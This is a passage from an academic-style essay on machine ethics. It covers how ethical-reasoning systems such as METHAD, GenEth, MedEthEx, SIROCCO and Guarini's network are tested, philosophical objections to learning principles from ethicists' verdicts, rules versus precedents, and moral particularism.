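Meier and colleagues took their cases from published collections of clinical ethics committee cases. They had only 69, so they used stratified k-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into groups with a similar mix of answers, trained on all but one group, tested on the group left out, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing.

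| | Training cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ethicists | 92% | 75% |
| Average distance from the ethicists' answer, on the scale from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

METHAD got about a quarter of new cases wrong, about three times its error rate on the cases it had learned from. If we combined its two agreement rates in the proportions of the Andersons' test, with 17 training cases for every 11 held-out ones, the overall figure would be 85 per cent. That happens to equal GenEth's agreement with the outside ethicists. GenEth could therefore have an equally high failure rate on new cases, but the matching figure doesn't show that it does, since its dilemmas are much narrower and it fits its training verdicts perfectly.

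METHAD's held-out score of 75 per cent is impressive only if approvals and rejections are fairly balanced, because a program that always gave the more common answer would score as high as that answer's share of the cases. With 69 cases, a few different outcomes would also change the score noticeably. Meier and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and think a more robust adviser would need hundreds more cases.

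They also interpret the score modestly, writing that ethics committees' decisions aren't objectively correct and that METHAD is meant to reproduce the recommendations such committees typically make. The Andersons, however, want their principles to guide machines towards the right action, so they need agreement with ethicists to be evidence that the principles are right.

### From what people judge to what is right

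Testing any system requires a ground truth, a set of answers the tester can treat as correct. A survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), points out that wide agreement doesn't provide one. Until about a century and a half ago, people in much of the world agreed that slavery was acceptable. If an engineer of that time had run an Ethical Turing Test with respected moralists, a principle that permitted slavery might have passed.

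Some other ways of evaluating machines don't ask people for verdicts, but they don't solve this problem. A model checker, for instance, is a program that searches every state a machine can reach to confirm that it obeys a specification. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes work of this kind alongside the Ethical Turing Test. Model checking can prove that a robot always follows its ethical rules, which a 28-question test can't do, but it can't show that the rules are good. Another survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), predicts that researchers will keep testing with dilemmas because nobody has proposed an objective alternative.

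Another objection is that a machine might imitate ethical answers without being a moral agent. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) attributes this view to Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who rejected the related Moral Turing Test, arguing that imitation can't be the basis of moral agency. The article replies that the test may still be useful if the goal is only to align machines with human values. This reply fits the Andersons' position, since they don't claim that their machines are full moral agents and think building one would be a bad idea.

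The harder objection is that the people in the test might be wrong. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), grant that the Andersons have done more than anyone to develop machine ethics and agree that it should be based on principles, but object that an intuition isn't an argument. They add that one of the main reasons for building self-driving cars is to avoid accidents caused by human error, so it makes little sense to train the cars on human moral intuition if it is also unreliable.

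Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, turn this into a logical objection. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is a claim about what people think, while "lying is unethical" is a claim about how they should act. No valid argument leads from premises of the first kind alone to a conclusion of the second kind, which philosophers call the is-ought gap. In the antibiotic case, the objection is that "ethicists judge that the worker should accept the refusal" doesn't entail "the worker should accept the refusal".

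Adding a premise that connects the two would make the argument valid. Kim and colleagues consider the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, and reply that it would itself need justifying. They are right about that premise, but the Andersons need only the weaker premise that if ethicists have thought carefully about a case and agree on it, their verdict is probably correct. A doctor who relies on a panel of radiologists makes a similar assumption. The doctor can't deduce from the panel's opinion that the patient has a tumour, but the opinion can still be good evidence. The is-ought gap shows that the Andersons need this premise and doesn't show that it is false.

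Kim and colleagues also argue that learning principles from judgements is viciously circular, because one already needs principles to decide which judgements are good enough to learn from. Rawls's conditions for considered judgements partly answer this objection, because they don't require any view about which verdicts are correct. But a calm and disinterested judge can still share the prejudices of the time, and it is hard to see how to recognise those prejudices without appealing to some moral principle.

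### Principles that don't come from cases

Hooker and Kim propose deriving principles from what it means to act for a reason. They describe an action as an action plan, a statement of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". If certain reasons justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. This leads to their generalisation principle, which requires that I can rationally believe my reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted as I do.

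In their notation, *C*(*a*) means that the reasons apply to agent *a*, and *A*(*a*) means that *a* performs the action. P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that *a* can rationally believe it. The plan passes only if

◇P( *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x* ( *C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*) ) )

In words, *a* can rationally believe that it is possible for the reasons to apply and for *a* to act on them while everyone else with those reasons does the same.

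Suppose a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. Many other customers have the same two reasons. If they all stole watches, the shop would lock the display and install cameras, and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Applying the test requires knowing how shops react to theft, but it doesn't require an ethicist's verdict on theft. In the 2021 article, machine learning supplies such factual information and has no role in choosing the principles.

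The test depends on describing the agent's reasons correctly. An ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with the boss turns on the siren to get through heavy traffic. If the reasons are that specific, the plan might pass, because the situation is so rare that it would hardly affect the city if every driver did the same. Hooker and Kim reply that this driver would probably also use the siren when late to collect the children. The real reason is then that it is important to be on time, and a plan based on that more general reason fails. Their reply is sensible, but someone still has to judge which reasons are the real ones. The Andersons have a similar problem when they decide which features describe a case.

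Hooker and Kim also treat autonomy differently. In their view, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with that person's action plan. If you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming, and I pull you out of the way of a car you haven't noticed, I haven't violated your autonomy, because your plan didn't include stepping in front of a car. In one of GenEth's driving cases, the driver hasn't begun to brake for a person ahead. Anderson and Anderson count taking control as a violation of the driver's autonomy, but one outweighed by preventing harm. On Hooker and Kim's account there may be no violation to outweigh, since the driver presumably doesn't plan to hit anyone.

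Hooker and Kim's criticism of how the Andersons handle autonomy is less convincing, because it assumes that the system adds up its duties, which learned principles don't do. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, they argue, the Andersons would have to rate the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to avoid endorsing the false testimony. But MedEthEx's first clause makes it preferable to accept a fully autonomous refusal however much benefit is at stake, and a similar clause could protect the manager from any number of shareholders. Hooker and Kim do show that the published scales can't represent how many people an action affects.

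The example also relies on the method that Hooker and Kim want to replace. It works as an objection because readers judge that imprisoning the manager would be wrong, which is a judgement about a particular case. Kim and colleagues say they don't defend their chosen principles in detail and leave that to the literature on moral theory. Someone who doubts the generalisation principle will want to know whether it gives acceptable answers in particular cases, so intuitions still serve as a check even if they aren't the starting point. The two approaches differ more in how much weight they give case judgements than in whether they use them.

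### How reliable are ethicists?

If the Andersons rely on ethicists' agreement as evidence, the strength of that evidence depends on how ethicists reach their verdicts. Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons as saying that thinking "long and deeply" about ethics produces expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas.

Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's. Their support for this in the 2018 paper is weak, as they partly admit in a footnote. The review they cite examines whether ethicists act consistently with their beliefs. It doesn't directly study their intuitions, which can be correct even when their behaviour is not, as when an ethicist rightly judges that one should keep a promise and then breaks it.

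The 2021 article draws on more relevant research, including work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman on how the order and framing of cases affect philosophers' judgements. Kim and colleagues take this research to show that ethicists' verdicts on cases are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's. If so, ethicists may still know more about the arguments and notice more relevant features, but their verdicts don't deserve special trust merely because they are professionals.

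An order effect occurs when someone's verdict on one case depends on which case came before it. GenEth could be affected because an ethicist enters its cases one after another. The Ethical Turing Test couldn't easily have detected the problem. Anderson and Anderson report that its six driving questions from the training set followed the order in which they had presented those cases. If the order swayed the project's ethicist towards a verdict, it could have swayed the other four the same way, and the result would have looked like agreement. Giving each ethicist the questions in a different random order would have been an easy precaution.

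Consulting several ethicists protects against independent mistakes. If five ethicists each independently had a one in five chance of getting a question wrong, all five would be wrong on only about one question in 3,000. But consulting more ethicists doesn't protect against a bias they share, which is why the example of slavery is so awkward for the Andersons.

Learning from very few cases makes any bias the ethicists share more serious. For MedEthEx, the verdict on the antibiotic patient alone determined its answer for every fully autonomous refusal. If ethicists give too much weight to religious reasons, say, the error could spread to patients whose reasons aren't religious. METHAD is somewhat less vulnerable because it doesn't have to fit every training verdict, so the rest can outweigh a few odd ones. But it has no means of checking whether the verdict it overrode was the mistaken one.

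Public approval is no better as a test of correctness. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents In A Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, without knowing who had produced each one. Participants rated the model's reasoning as better on almost every dimension. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, suggested in response that such models may tend to repeat generally accepted moral positions, which people find persuasive. If so, high ratings would show how well the model had learned its readers' opinions.

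### The Andersons' replies

In 2018 the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued against building machines that make moral decisions. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects answers from eight researchers, including both Andersons. Several of the Andersons' answers are also relevant to the objection from intuition.

One of the Andersons' replies is that they use only clear cases, in which applied ethicists agree on both the relevant features and the right action. This is a reasonable answer to worries about random error, because people are presumably less easily swayed when a case is clear. It also makes trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies, a poor guide to how reliable the training verdicts are. The Andersons complain that critics assume every ethical dilemma is a matter of life and death, when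 the Andersons' eldercare robot mostly has to balance things like a patient's wishes, a doctor's instructions and its own battery level.

They also say that their approach doesn't permit inconsistency, since the ethicist must resolve any contradiction before the program produces a principle. This catches opposite verdicts on cases with the same description, but not a consistent prejudice. A slaveholder who always ranked the owner's interests above the slave's would have given GenEth cases with no contradictions. An order effect can also go unnoticed, because the affected cases usually have different descriptions. Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the same article, doubts that all contradictions can be resolved, since every ethical theory has its limits. She adds that people trust each other without perfect consistency.

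A third reply, from the Andersons, is that evolution has made people favour themselves and their own group, but a machine needn't inherit this bias. They also think that asking how machines should treat us encourages impartiality, because nobody knows whether they will one day be the frail patient or the healthy relative. They compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The comparison helps more with some questions than with others. Everyone might become a patient, but an ethicist who doesn't drive, or who belongs to no religious minority, may find it easy to guess which side of a dispute they will never be on.

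The Andersons would keep autonomous machines out of disputed domains. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* supports this kind of caution. It concludes that the philosophical difficulties of evaluation have limited practical importance as long as machines stay in mundane settings and away from complex ethical paradoxes.

### Does consensus leave out the hard cases?

Hooker and Kim object that a system like the Andersons' is "helpless" when ethicists disagree. A machine may have to act anyway, and not choosing is itself a choice. In the driving dilemma, a car that declines to decide whether to take control leaves the driver alone, which is one of the two options. MedEthEx could hand a difficult decision back to the health worker, but a car about to hit someone has no time to consult anybody. Ben Byford, another contributor to the 2019 article, makes the same point about speed. The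 Andersons can answer that people should decide in advance not to use a machine in such a domain. That policy is coherent, but it leads to more harm overall if the machine would have prevented more harm than it caused.

It is also hard to know in advance where ethicists agree. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a care robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine, which seems a mundane dilemma. The Andersons see a conflict between autonomy and preventing harm, and say that if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. Neely agrees that a robot responsible for someone's health should probably refuse. But if the robot exists only to fetch things its owner can't reach, she thinks it should bring the wine, and for a dying patient in palliative care the harm to health would probably not matter. These answers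 may all be compatible, but to turn them into a principle, the designers would need features for the robot's purpose and the patient's prognosis. Each new feature creates more combinations on which ethicists might differ.

The Ethical Turing Test had the same difficulty. Although its questions came from the Andersons' own domains, the outside ethicists split evenly on six of the questions. GenEth answered all six without indicating that they were contested.

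How much the policy excludes depends on why a case is hard. Some cases are hard only because there are so many of them, or because a decision must be made quickly. Ethicists would agree about each one if asked, but nobody can consult them about thousands of combinations while a car is moving. A principle is useful for these cases, and restricting the method to areas of consensus doesn't exclude them.

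Other cases are hard because thoughtful people disagree about them or have no clear intuition. The Andersons' example of the promise to clean the gutters was partly such a case, since someone might have no intuition about it. Hooker and Kim note that the Andersons have also hoped for breakthroughs on dilemmas that human ethicists can't resolve. A rule for these cases would have to go beyond the existing consensus, and under the Andersons' policy a machine may not act on the rule in such cases.

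A principle might still help people settle such a dispute, even if no machine is allowed to use it. In the 2019 article, the Andersons hope to discover principles that are implicit in ethicists' judgements but that nobody has stated. Someone who saw that a rule fitted every clear case might come to trust it in an unclear one, as Rawls expected.

The clear cases often fit more than one rule. MedEthEx's four verdicts, for instance, left two other cases open, so two ethicists could accept all four verdicts and still disagree about those two cases. Stating the program's rule wouldn't settle their argument, because the ethicist who rejects it could state a different rule that fits the same four verdicts.

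## When is it better to keep the cases than to replace them with a rule?

If two ethicists can accept the same four verdicts and still draw different rules from them, it might be safer to keep the verdicts and not use a rule. A machine or a health worker would compare each new case directly with the judged ones. Whether this is better depends on what a rule adds to the cases.

### Summaries and practices

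In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls described two conceptions of rules. On the *summary* conception, people first decide particular cases on their merits, notice that similar cases keep coming up, and record the usual answer so that they can decide faster next time. Rawls imagined someone who decides, perhaps in several cases, not to tell a fatally ill patient what his illness is, and then adopts a rule against telling such patients. On this view, the rule has no authority of its own. Anyone may ask whether the earlier decisions were mistaken, and people who could judge every case quickly and without error would need no rules.

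On the *practice* conception, the rule comes before the cases, because the actions it governs can't exist without it. A person can swing a bat anywhere but can strike out only in a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole hasn't understood the game. He may argue that baseball should allow four strikes, but then he is acting as a reformer, not as a player. Rawls thought promising works the same way. The point of a promise is to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits, so that other people can plan. A man who promised his dying father to handle the estate a certain way can't excuse himself by showing that something else would be slightly better, even if nobody else knows about the promise.

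A principle learned from case judgements begins as a summary of them. Ethicists can judge whether to accept a patient's refusal of antibiotics before anyone has stated a rule about it, and MedEthEx only condenses their verdicts. If we treat the principle only as a summary, we have no reason to prefer it to an ethicist's careful judgement about a new case. The Andersons accept this, since they would treat the ethicist's verdict as another case to learn from.

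A hospital could still turn the summary into a rule of practice by making it part of a health worker's job. The worker would then justify accepting a patient's refusal by citing the rule, and anyone who thought the rule wrong would have to persuade the hospital to change it. Rawls allowed that some rules fit the summary conception and others the practice conception. A robot that runs a learned principle is already in the worker's position, because its designers can revise the principle but the robot can't set it aside when a case looks unusual.

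### Following a rule one disagrees with

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why it can make sense to put people in that position. He describes a rule as an *entrenched* generalisation, meaning that people treat it as a reason for acting even where its purpose would favour acting differently. A restaurant may ban dogs to spare its customers annoyance, but the ban also keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and it lets in a child who screams. A manager who ignored the ban whenever it failed to serve its purpose would be applying the purpose instead, and the ban would make no difference.

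Schauer grants that entrenched rules give some wrong results that perfect judgement would avoid. In return, people spend less effort on each decision and others can predict what they will do. Without a rule, people must also rely on their own imperfect judgement. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 5 of every 100 refusals of treatment, and a busy health worker would misjudge 10 others. The rule is right in 10 of the 15 cases where they disagree. If she overrides it whenever she disagrees, she makes 10 mistakes instead of 5, while believing each time that she is correcting the rule. If all mistakes are equally serious, she should override it only in the kinds of case where she is right in more than half of her disagreements with it.

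The hospital can therefore have good reason to insist on the rule, while a worker who is confident that the rule is wrong this time has good reason to break it. Schauer calls this uncomfortable consequence an asymmetry of authority.

The Andersons' principles provide only some of the benefits Schauer claims for rules. They save the effort of weighing but not of foreseeing harm. They are also less predictable than a statute, because the program relearns its clauses whenever an ethicist adds a verdict, and this can reverse its answers to other cases.

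### Reasoning from paradigm cases

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin came to trust cases more than rules after working with an American national commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. They recall in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the commission's members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed about the reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people are often surer of their verdicts on cases than of any principle that might support them. They defended *casuistry*, an old method of moral reasoning that compares a new case with paradigm cases, whose verdicts nobody seriously doubts.

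Suppose an engineer who chooses suppliers accepts a present from one of them. A large secret payment before the contract is clearly a bribe, and a cheap pen that the firm gives to every visitor clearly isn't. An expensive dinner after the contract falls between them. A casuist would compare the dinner's value, timing, secrecy and likely effect on the engineer's next choice with those of the two clear cases, and might reach only a tentative opinion. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, counts casuistry among the "bottom-up" techniques for such problems, because it relies on moral intuitions rather than moral theories.

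The commission's experience supports the Andersons' belief that people can agree on cases, but it also suggests a problem for the next step of their method, which requires ethicists to agree on the features of a case as well as the verdict. Anderson and Anderson say GenEth can show whether a disagreement is about the features, their degrees or their relative weights. But two people who reach the same verdict for different reasons may not notice that they disagree until they judge a new case differently.

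Casuistry has its own weakness, because nobody has fixed what counts as a close resemblance between cases. An engineer who wants to accept the dinner can always compare it with the pen. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of excusing almost anything in this way, and the "abuse" in Jonsen and Toulmin's title refers to that reputation. A computer program at least has to apply the same measure of resemblance to everyone.

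### Finding the relevant cases

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built several programs that compare cases. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) presents the first, which takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons that apply to both, those that apply to only one, and those that apply more strongly in one than in the other.

McLaren and Ashley designed their later program, SIROCCO, to help engineers and students analyse new ethical problems (*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, 1999). It searches engineering ethics cases that a professional board has decided, and retrieves similar cases and provisions of the ethics code that may be relevant. The user then decides what to do.

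In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) kept the cases because he thinks a principle such as "put public safety first" is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define by intension so that people can deduce verdicts from it. An engineering code may state this principle without specifying which facts amount to a breach. When experts explain a decision, they link the principle to specific facts of the case, and over many decisions those links define it by extension. McLaren therefore recommends the kind of definition that the Andersons wanted to avoid. His lists have a more modest purpose, which is only to suggest which principles a new case might involve.

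A SIROCCO user first describes the new case in a limited language designed for the program. The program then searches in two stages and uses structural mapping, which compares how the facts relate to each other within each case. A list of facts alone can mislead, because two cases with the same people and danger can raise different questions, depending on whether the engineer hides the danger from the client or the client hides it from the engineer.

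McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that could not use the experts' links between principles and facts. The complete version was better at predicting which principles and past cases would be relevant to a new problem, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. This supports his claim that the links carry useful information, but it doesn't show whether engineers make better decisions with SIROCCO's help.

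A program that retrieves cases will usually return some, even when none in the collection is really similar. McLaren and Ashley (2001) concluded that SIROCCO should sometimes report that it lacks the knowledge to make a suggestion. They added three rules that use information about the matching process to decide when it should do so, and the rules improved its advice overall. GenEth's principles have no comparable safeguard, because a clause applies to every case that meets its minimums, however different that case is from the ones the ethicists judged.

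Describing cases in a special language takes a lot of work. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on SIROCCO's approach but uses a language model for this task. The system extracts nine kinds of element from ordinary text, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, and checks them against formal definitions. The paper's worked example is a case about an engineer's use of AI, from the ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers. The system extracted 134 elements and identified two conflicts between obligations, one of them between delivering on time and validating the work. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead and compared the case with 23 similar precedents. A user corrected and approved the results along the way. Rauch and Weber don't report how accurate the extraction is, so a committee using the system would still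 need to check the extracted elements against the original text.

### Classifying cases without a stated rule

A neural network can judge a new case without retrieving old ones or using a written rule. In 2013 the philosopher Marcello Guarini described a network that classifies cases of killing and allowing to die as permissible or impermissible. Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of the two actions, and a selection from six motives and eight consequences.

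The network takes in a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that build up a representation of the case, 24 context units that store the previous state of the hidden units, and one output unit. The correct output is 1 for a permissible case and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini found that the network learned much faster if he also supplied verdicts on the unfinished case as each phrase came in. Some versions couldn't learn the cases at all if he supplied only the final verdict.

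He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. Four training cases involved killing someone to escape an imposed burden, which he marked impermissible. Another four involved allowing someone to die for the same reason, which he marked permissible. The test set contained 33 more cases of each kind, and the network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of allowing someone to die as permissible.

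These cases come from an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself and let him die, then abortion may be permissible when a pregnancy results from rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make another life depend on yours. Some people change their minds about abortion when they hear this. Guarini wanted to explain how these people could see the two cases as similar while giving them opposite verdicts.

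He treated each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, with the states of the network's 24 hidden units as its coordinates. He then measured how far a case lies from the group of permissible cases and from the group of impermissible ones, adjusting for how each group spreads out. A case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible group, although the network's final output was "impermissible".

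Other tests suggested why. Given only that Jack kills Jill, the network output "impermissible". When Guarini replaced "kills" with an input the network had never received, but kept the escape from an imposed burden, it output "permissible". He infers that killing always counts against an action and escaping a burden always counts in its favour, but that their relative strength changes between the hidden units and the output. He calls such a pattern a *contributory standard*. In the weak form he uses, it fixes only whether a feature counts for or against an action, and lets the feature's strength vary from case to case.

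Dominance requires a fixed direction, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to extend verdicts by dominance. But the evidence comes from one small network, trained on verdicts that Guarini supplied. He also acknowledges that a different measure of distance might change which cases count as similar, and that he knows of no research on which measure people use.

The network only classifies cases and can't reconsider its verdicts. In earlier work, Guarini examined how people test and revise their classifications with contrast cases, and concluded that those who reject moral principles may underestimate the importance of some of them. Thomson's argument shows how a principle could enter this process. Someone who finds abortion similar to her violinist case can change either verdict or keep both. To keep both, they have to say that the difference between killing and letting die matters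 here, and that claim has consequences for other cases. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds that such standards should be *surveyable*, or restricted in length and complexity. A list of exceptions that is too long to use as a premise can't guide anyone's reasoning.

Retraining the network on a revised verdict might also change verdicts that nobody meant to revise, because the same 800 or so connection weights produce all its outputs.

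### Precedents that bind only so far

A court must follow a precedent if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. If the new case contains an important difference, the court may *distinguish* the precedent, leaving it in place without following it. The philosopher John Horty developed a formal model of this practice, and he and Ilaria Canavotto propose using it in machine ethics in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). Designers wouldn't need a complete rule in advance, because the rule would grow as different people decided cases.

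In Horty's model, each decision records the reasons on both sides, the outcome, and the reasons that the decision-maker gave for it. Let *U* be the set of reasons given for the outcome, and *V* the set of all the reasons on the losing side. The decision then establishes the ranking

*U* > *V*

The ranking still holds if one adds reasons to *U* or removes them from *V*, since neither change could help the losing side. A new decision is permissible as long as its ranking doesn't contradict earlier ones.

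The example below applies the model to refusals of treatment. In all three cases, a patient with an infection makes a fully autonomous decision to refuse an antibiotic.

| Decision | What is new | Outcome | Reason given | Ranking established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Accept | Autonomy | {autonomy} > {harm, lost benefit} |
| 2 | The infection is contagious | Try again | Danger to others | {danger to others} > {autonomy} |
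| 3 | The infection is contagious, but the patient agrees to stay in isolation | Accept | Autonomy and isolation together | {autonomy, isolation} > {harm, lost benefit, danger to others} |

In the second case, harm to the patient couldn't justify the worker trying again, because the first decision had already ranked autonomy above that harm. But the first case didn't involve danger to others, so she can distinguish her case from it. The first decision remains correct for patients who aren't contagious. The rule after the first decision was "accept a fully autonomous refusal". The second decision adds "unless the infection endangers others", and the third adds an exception to that exception for patients who agree to isolation.

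How far a decision binds depends partly on the reasons given for it. If the second worker had cited harm, lost benefit and danger to others together, her decision would have bound later workers only where all three were present, which is as far as dominance reaches. Because she cited only danger to others, her decision also covers a contagious patient who would suffer no harm himself.

The worker in the second case was also free to accept the refusal. If she had done so because of autonomy, later workers would have had to accept such refusals too, at least until a case differed in some further way. The rule can therefore depend on who happened to meet the first contagious patient, and the model has no test of whether that person decided well. The Andersons' policy would reduce this problem by making precedents only of decisions on which ethicists agree, but it would also leave more cases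 open.

### What does the rule add?

The four approaches differ in how they reach a verdict, and also in how people can check and revise it.

| | How one can explain a verdict | What a new verdict changes | Which new cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned principle | By citing a clause and the cases behind it | The program learns the clauses again, which may alter other answers | Any case that meets a clause, sometimes with a verdict for both actions |
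| SIROCCO | It gives no verdict, but the user can cite the cases it retrieves | The collection gains a case | Those similar enough to a stored case |
| Guarini's network | Only by analysing the network afterwards | Retraining adjusts the weights, which may alter other answers | Every case that its inputs can describe |
| Precedents | By citing an earlier decision and its stated reason | Open cases become settled, and settled ones stay as they were | Those that earlier decisions settle |

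If one relies on dominance alone, every judged case already works as a clause like those in the Andersons' principles. In MedEthEx's third case, trying again did better by 2 on preventing harm and by 2 on benefit, and worse by 2 on autonomy. By dominance, an action is preferable whenever its differentials on these duties are at least 2, 2 and −2. The program learned a clause of the same form, but lowered the first two minimums to 1 and −4 and kept the third at −2.

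Replacing the cases with a rule saves hardly any storage. MedEthEx needs twelve differentials to store its four cases and twelve minimums to store its four clauses. The driving dilemma needs 30 numbers for its six cases and 25 for its five clauses. The large saving comes from not listing a verdict for every possible case, and applying the judged cases by dominance saves just as much. The learned rule does cover more cases, because its minimums are lower.

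In the driving dilemma, much of the learned principle's extra coverage isn't useful, because for most sets of differentials the principle makes each action preferable to the other. Precedents can't do this unless one judged case already contradicts another by dominance. If one precedent favoured action A in a new case and another favoured action B, the losing action in B's precedent would have at least as much in its favour as the winning action in A's precedent. Dominance would then contradict one of the two verdicts.

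Rules and precedents also treat new features differently. When GenEth's ethicist added harm to the driving dilemma, the clause about staying in lane continued to apply however much harm was at stake, because no case had yet shown that harm could outweigh it. So the clause, which came from a case on an empty road, still applies against a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian. With precedents, the pedestrian is a new reason to swerve, so the earlier verdict doesn't apply and someone has to decide the case. Keeping the cases is safer when the designers may have overlooked an important feature, provided that someone is available to decide.

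Precedents don't solve every problem with ranking actions. Suppose a worker could choose among three responses to a refusal, with these duty levels:

| Action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the patient alone | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Suggest a milder treatment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep pressing for the original treatment | 2 | 2 | −1 |

MedEthEx's first case makes leaving the patient alone preferable to pressing them. Its third case makes pressing preferable to suggesting a milder treatment, and suggesting a milder treatment preferable to leaving the patient alone. These three preferences form a loop. No loop can arise in the original dilemma because it has only two actions.

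A machine can keep both the cases and the rule. If it justifies its actions by citing judged cases, it has to store them anyway, and it could also use them to check whether dominance settles a new case or the answer depends only on the lowered minimums. If the answer depends only on the minimums, a car that has to act immediately would still follow the clause, but it could record the situation so that its designers could ask ethicists for a verdict before another car faces it.

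## Can moral judgement be captured by principles at all?

A machine that keeps its judged cases and extends them by dominance still relies on each feature always counting in the same direction. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that reasons work like this. Particularism is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. If Dancy is right, dominance can fail, and so can any clause that gives its features a fixed direction.

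One motive for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout the history of the subject and none of their proposals has won wide agreement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out. This record counts more against a principle for the whole of morality than against one for a single type of dilemma, but Dancy's argument threatens both.

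### Reasons that change sides

The argument starts from the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy begins with belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no reason to believe it is red.

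Dancy thinks reasons for action vary in the same way, and sees no grounds for treating moral reasons as an exception:

- The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life, it is a reason to do it.
- A promise is usually a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if one has promised to break one's next three promises.
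- It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow while he works, but that is no reason to wipe it.

The torturer is the most convincing of these examples. In the first, one could reply that the protester's real reason is to change the law, and that breaking it is only the means. The promise to break promises is more a puzzle than a clear reversal, since one could hold that every promise involved gives some reason and the reasons conflict.

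Ross thought that each duty always counts in the same direction, but that no rule leads from our duties to a verdict. Dancy agrees that there is no such rule, but denies that a duty always counts in the same direction. The Andersons accept Ross's view that it does, and try to supply a rule for reaching the verdict.

Dancy also distinguishes reasons from the conditions that enable or disable them. Suppose you promise to help a friend move house. The promise is a reason to help, but it wouldn't be if your friend had forced you to make it. The absence of force enables the promise to be a reason, but isn't a further reason to help. Conditions can also change a reason's strength. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it, a stronger reason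 if the mood is too sombre, and perhaps no reason if the remark is offensive.

A defender of principles can try to build all the conditions into the reason, so that the reason to help is that you promised, nobody forced you, and what you promised isn't immoral. Dancy answers that this long statement guarantees that there is a reason to help somewhere inside it, but isn't itself that reason. For a machine, the distinction affects explanations more than choices. A rule that lists the right conditions will give the right verdict whether or not we call each condition a reason, but a machine that defends its choice by citing the whole rule will wrongly present "nobody forced you" as a reason to help.

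### Is there a pattern to learn?

John McDowell, who influenced the particularists but doesn't usually call himself one, described a person who knows what to do as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", not as someone who applies universal principles. He also suggested that the actions to which a moral concept applies may share nothing that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls this the shapeless thesis. If it is true of cruelty, an outsider who studied a long list of cruel acts, described only by who did what to whom, might still be unable to tell whether a new act was cruel.

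If the shapelessness thesis is true, the Andersons' method will have more trouble deriving moral features from plain facts than relating those features to a verdict. Features such as harm and respect for autonomy are already partly moral, so a clause that relates them to a verdict could be true even if the verdict had no pattern in non-moral terms. But the eldercare robot needs a decision tree to turn perceptions such as "refused medication" into duty levels, and the thesis implies that no such tree could work in general.

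Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out how closely moral judgements follow descriptive information. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. Their main argument is about how anyone learns to do this:

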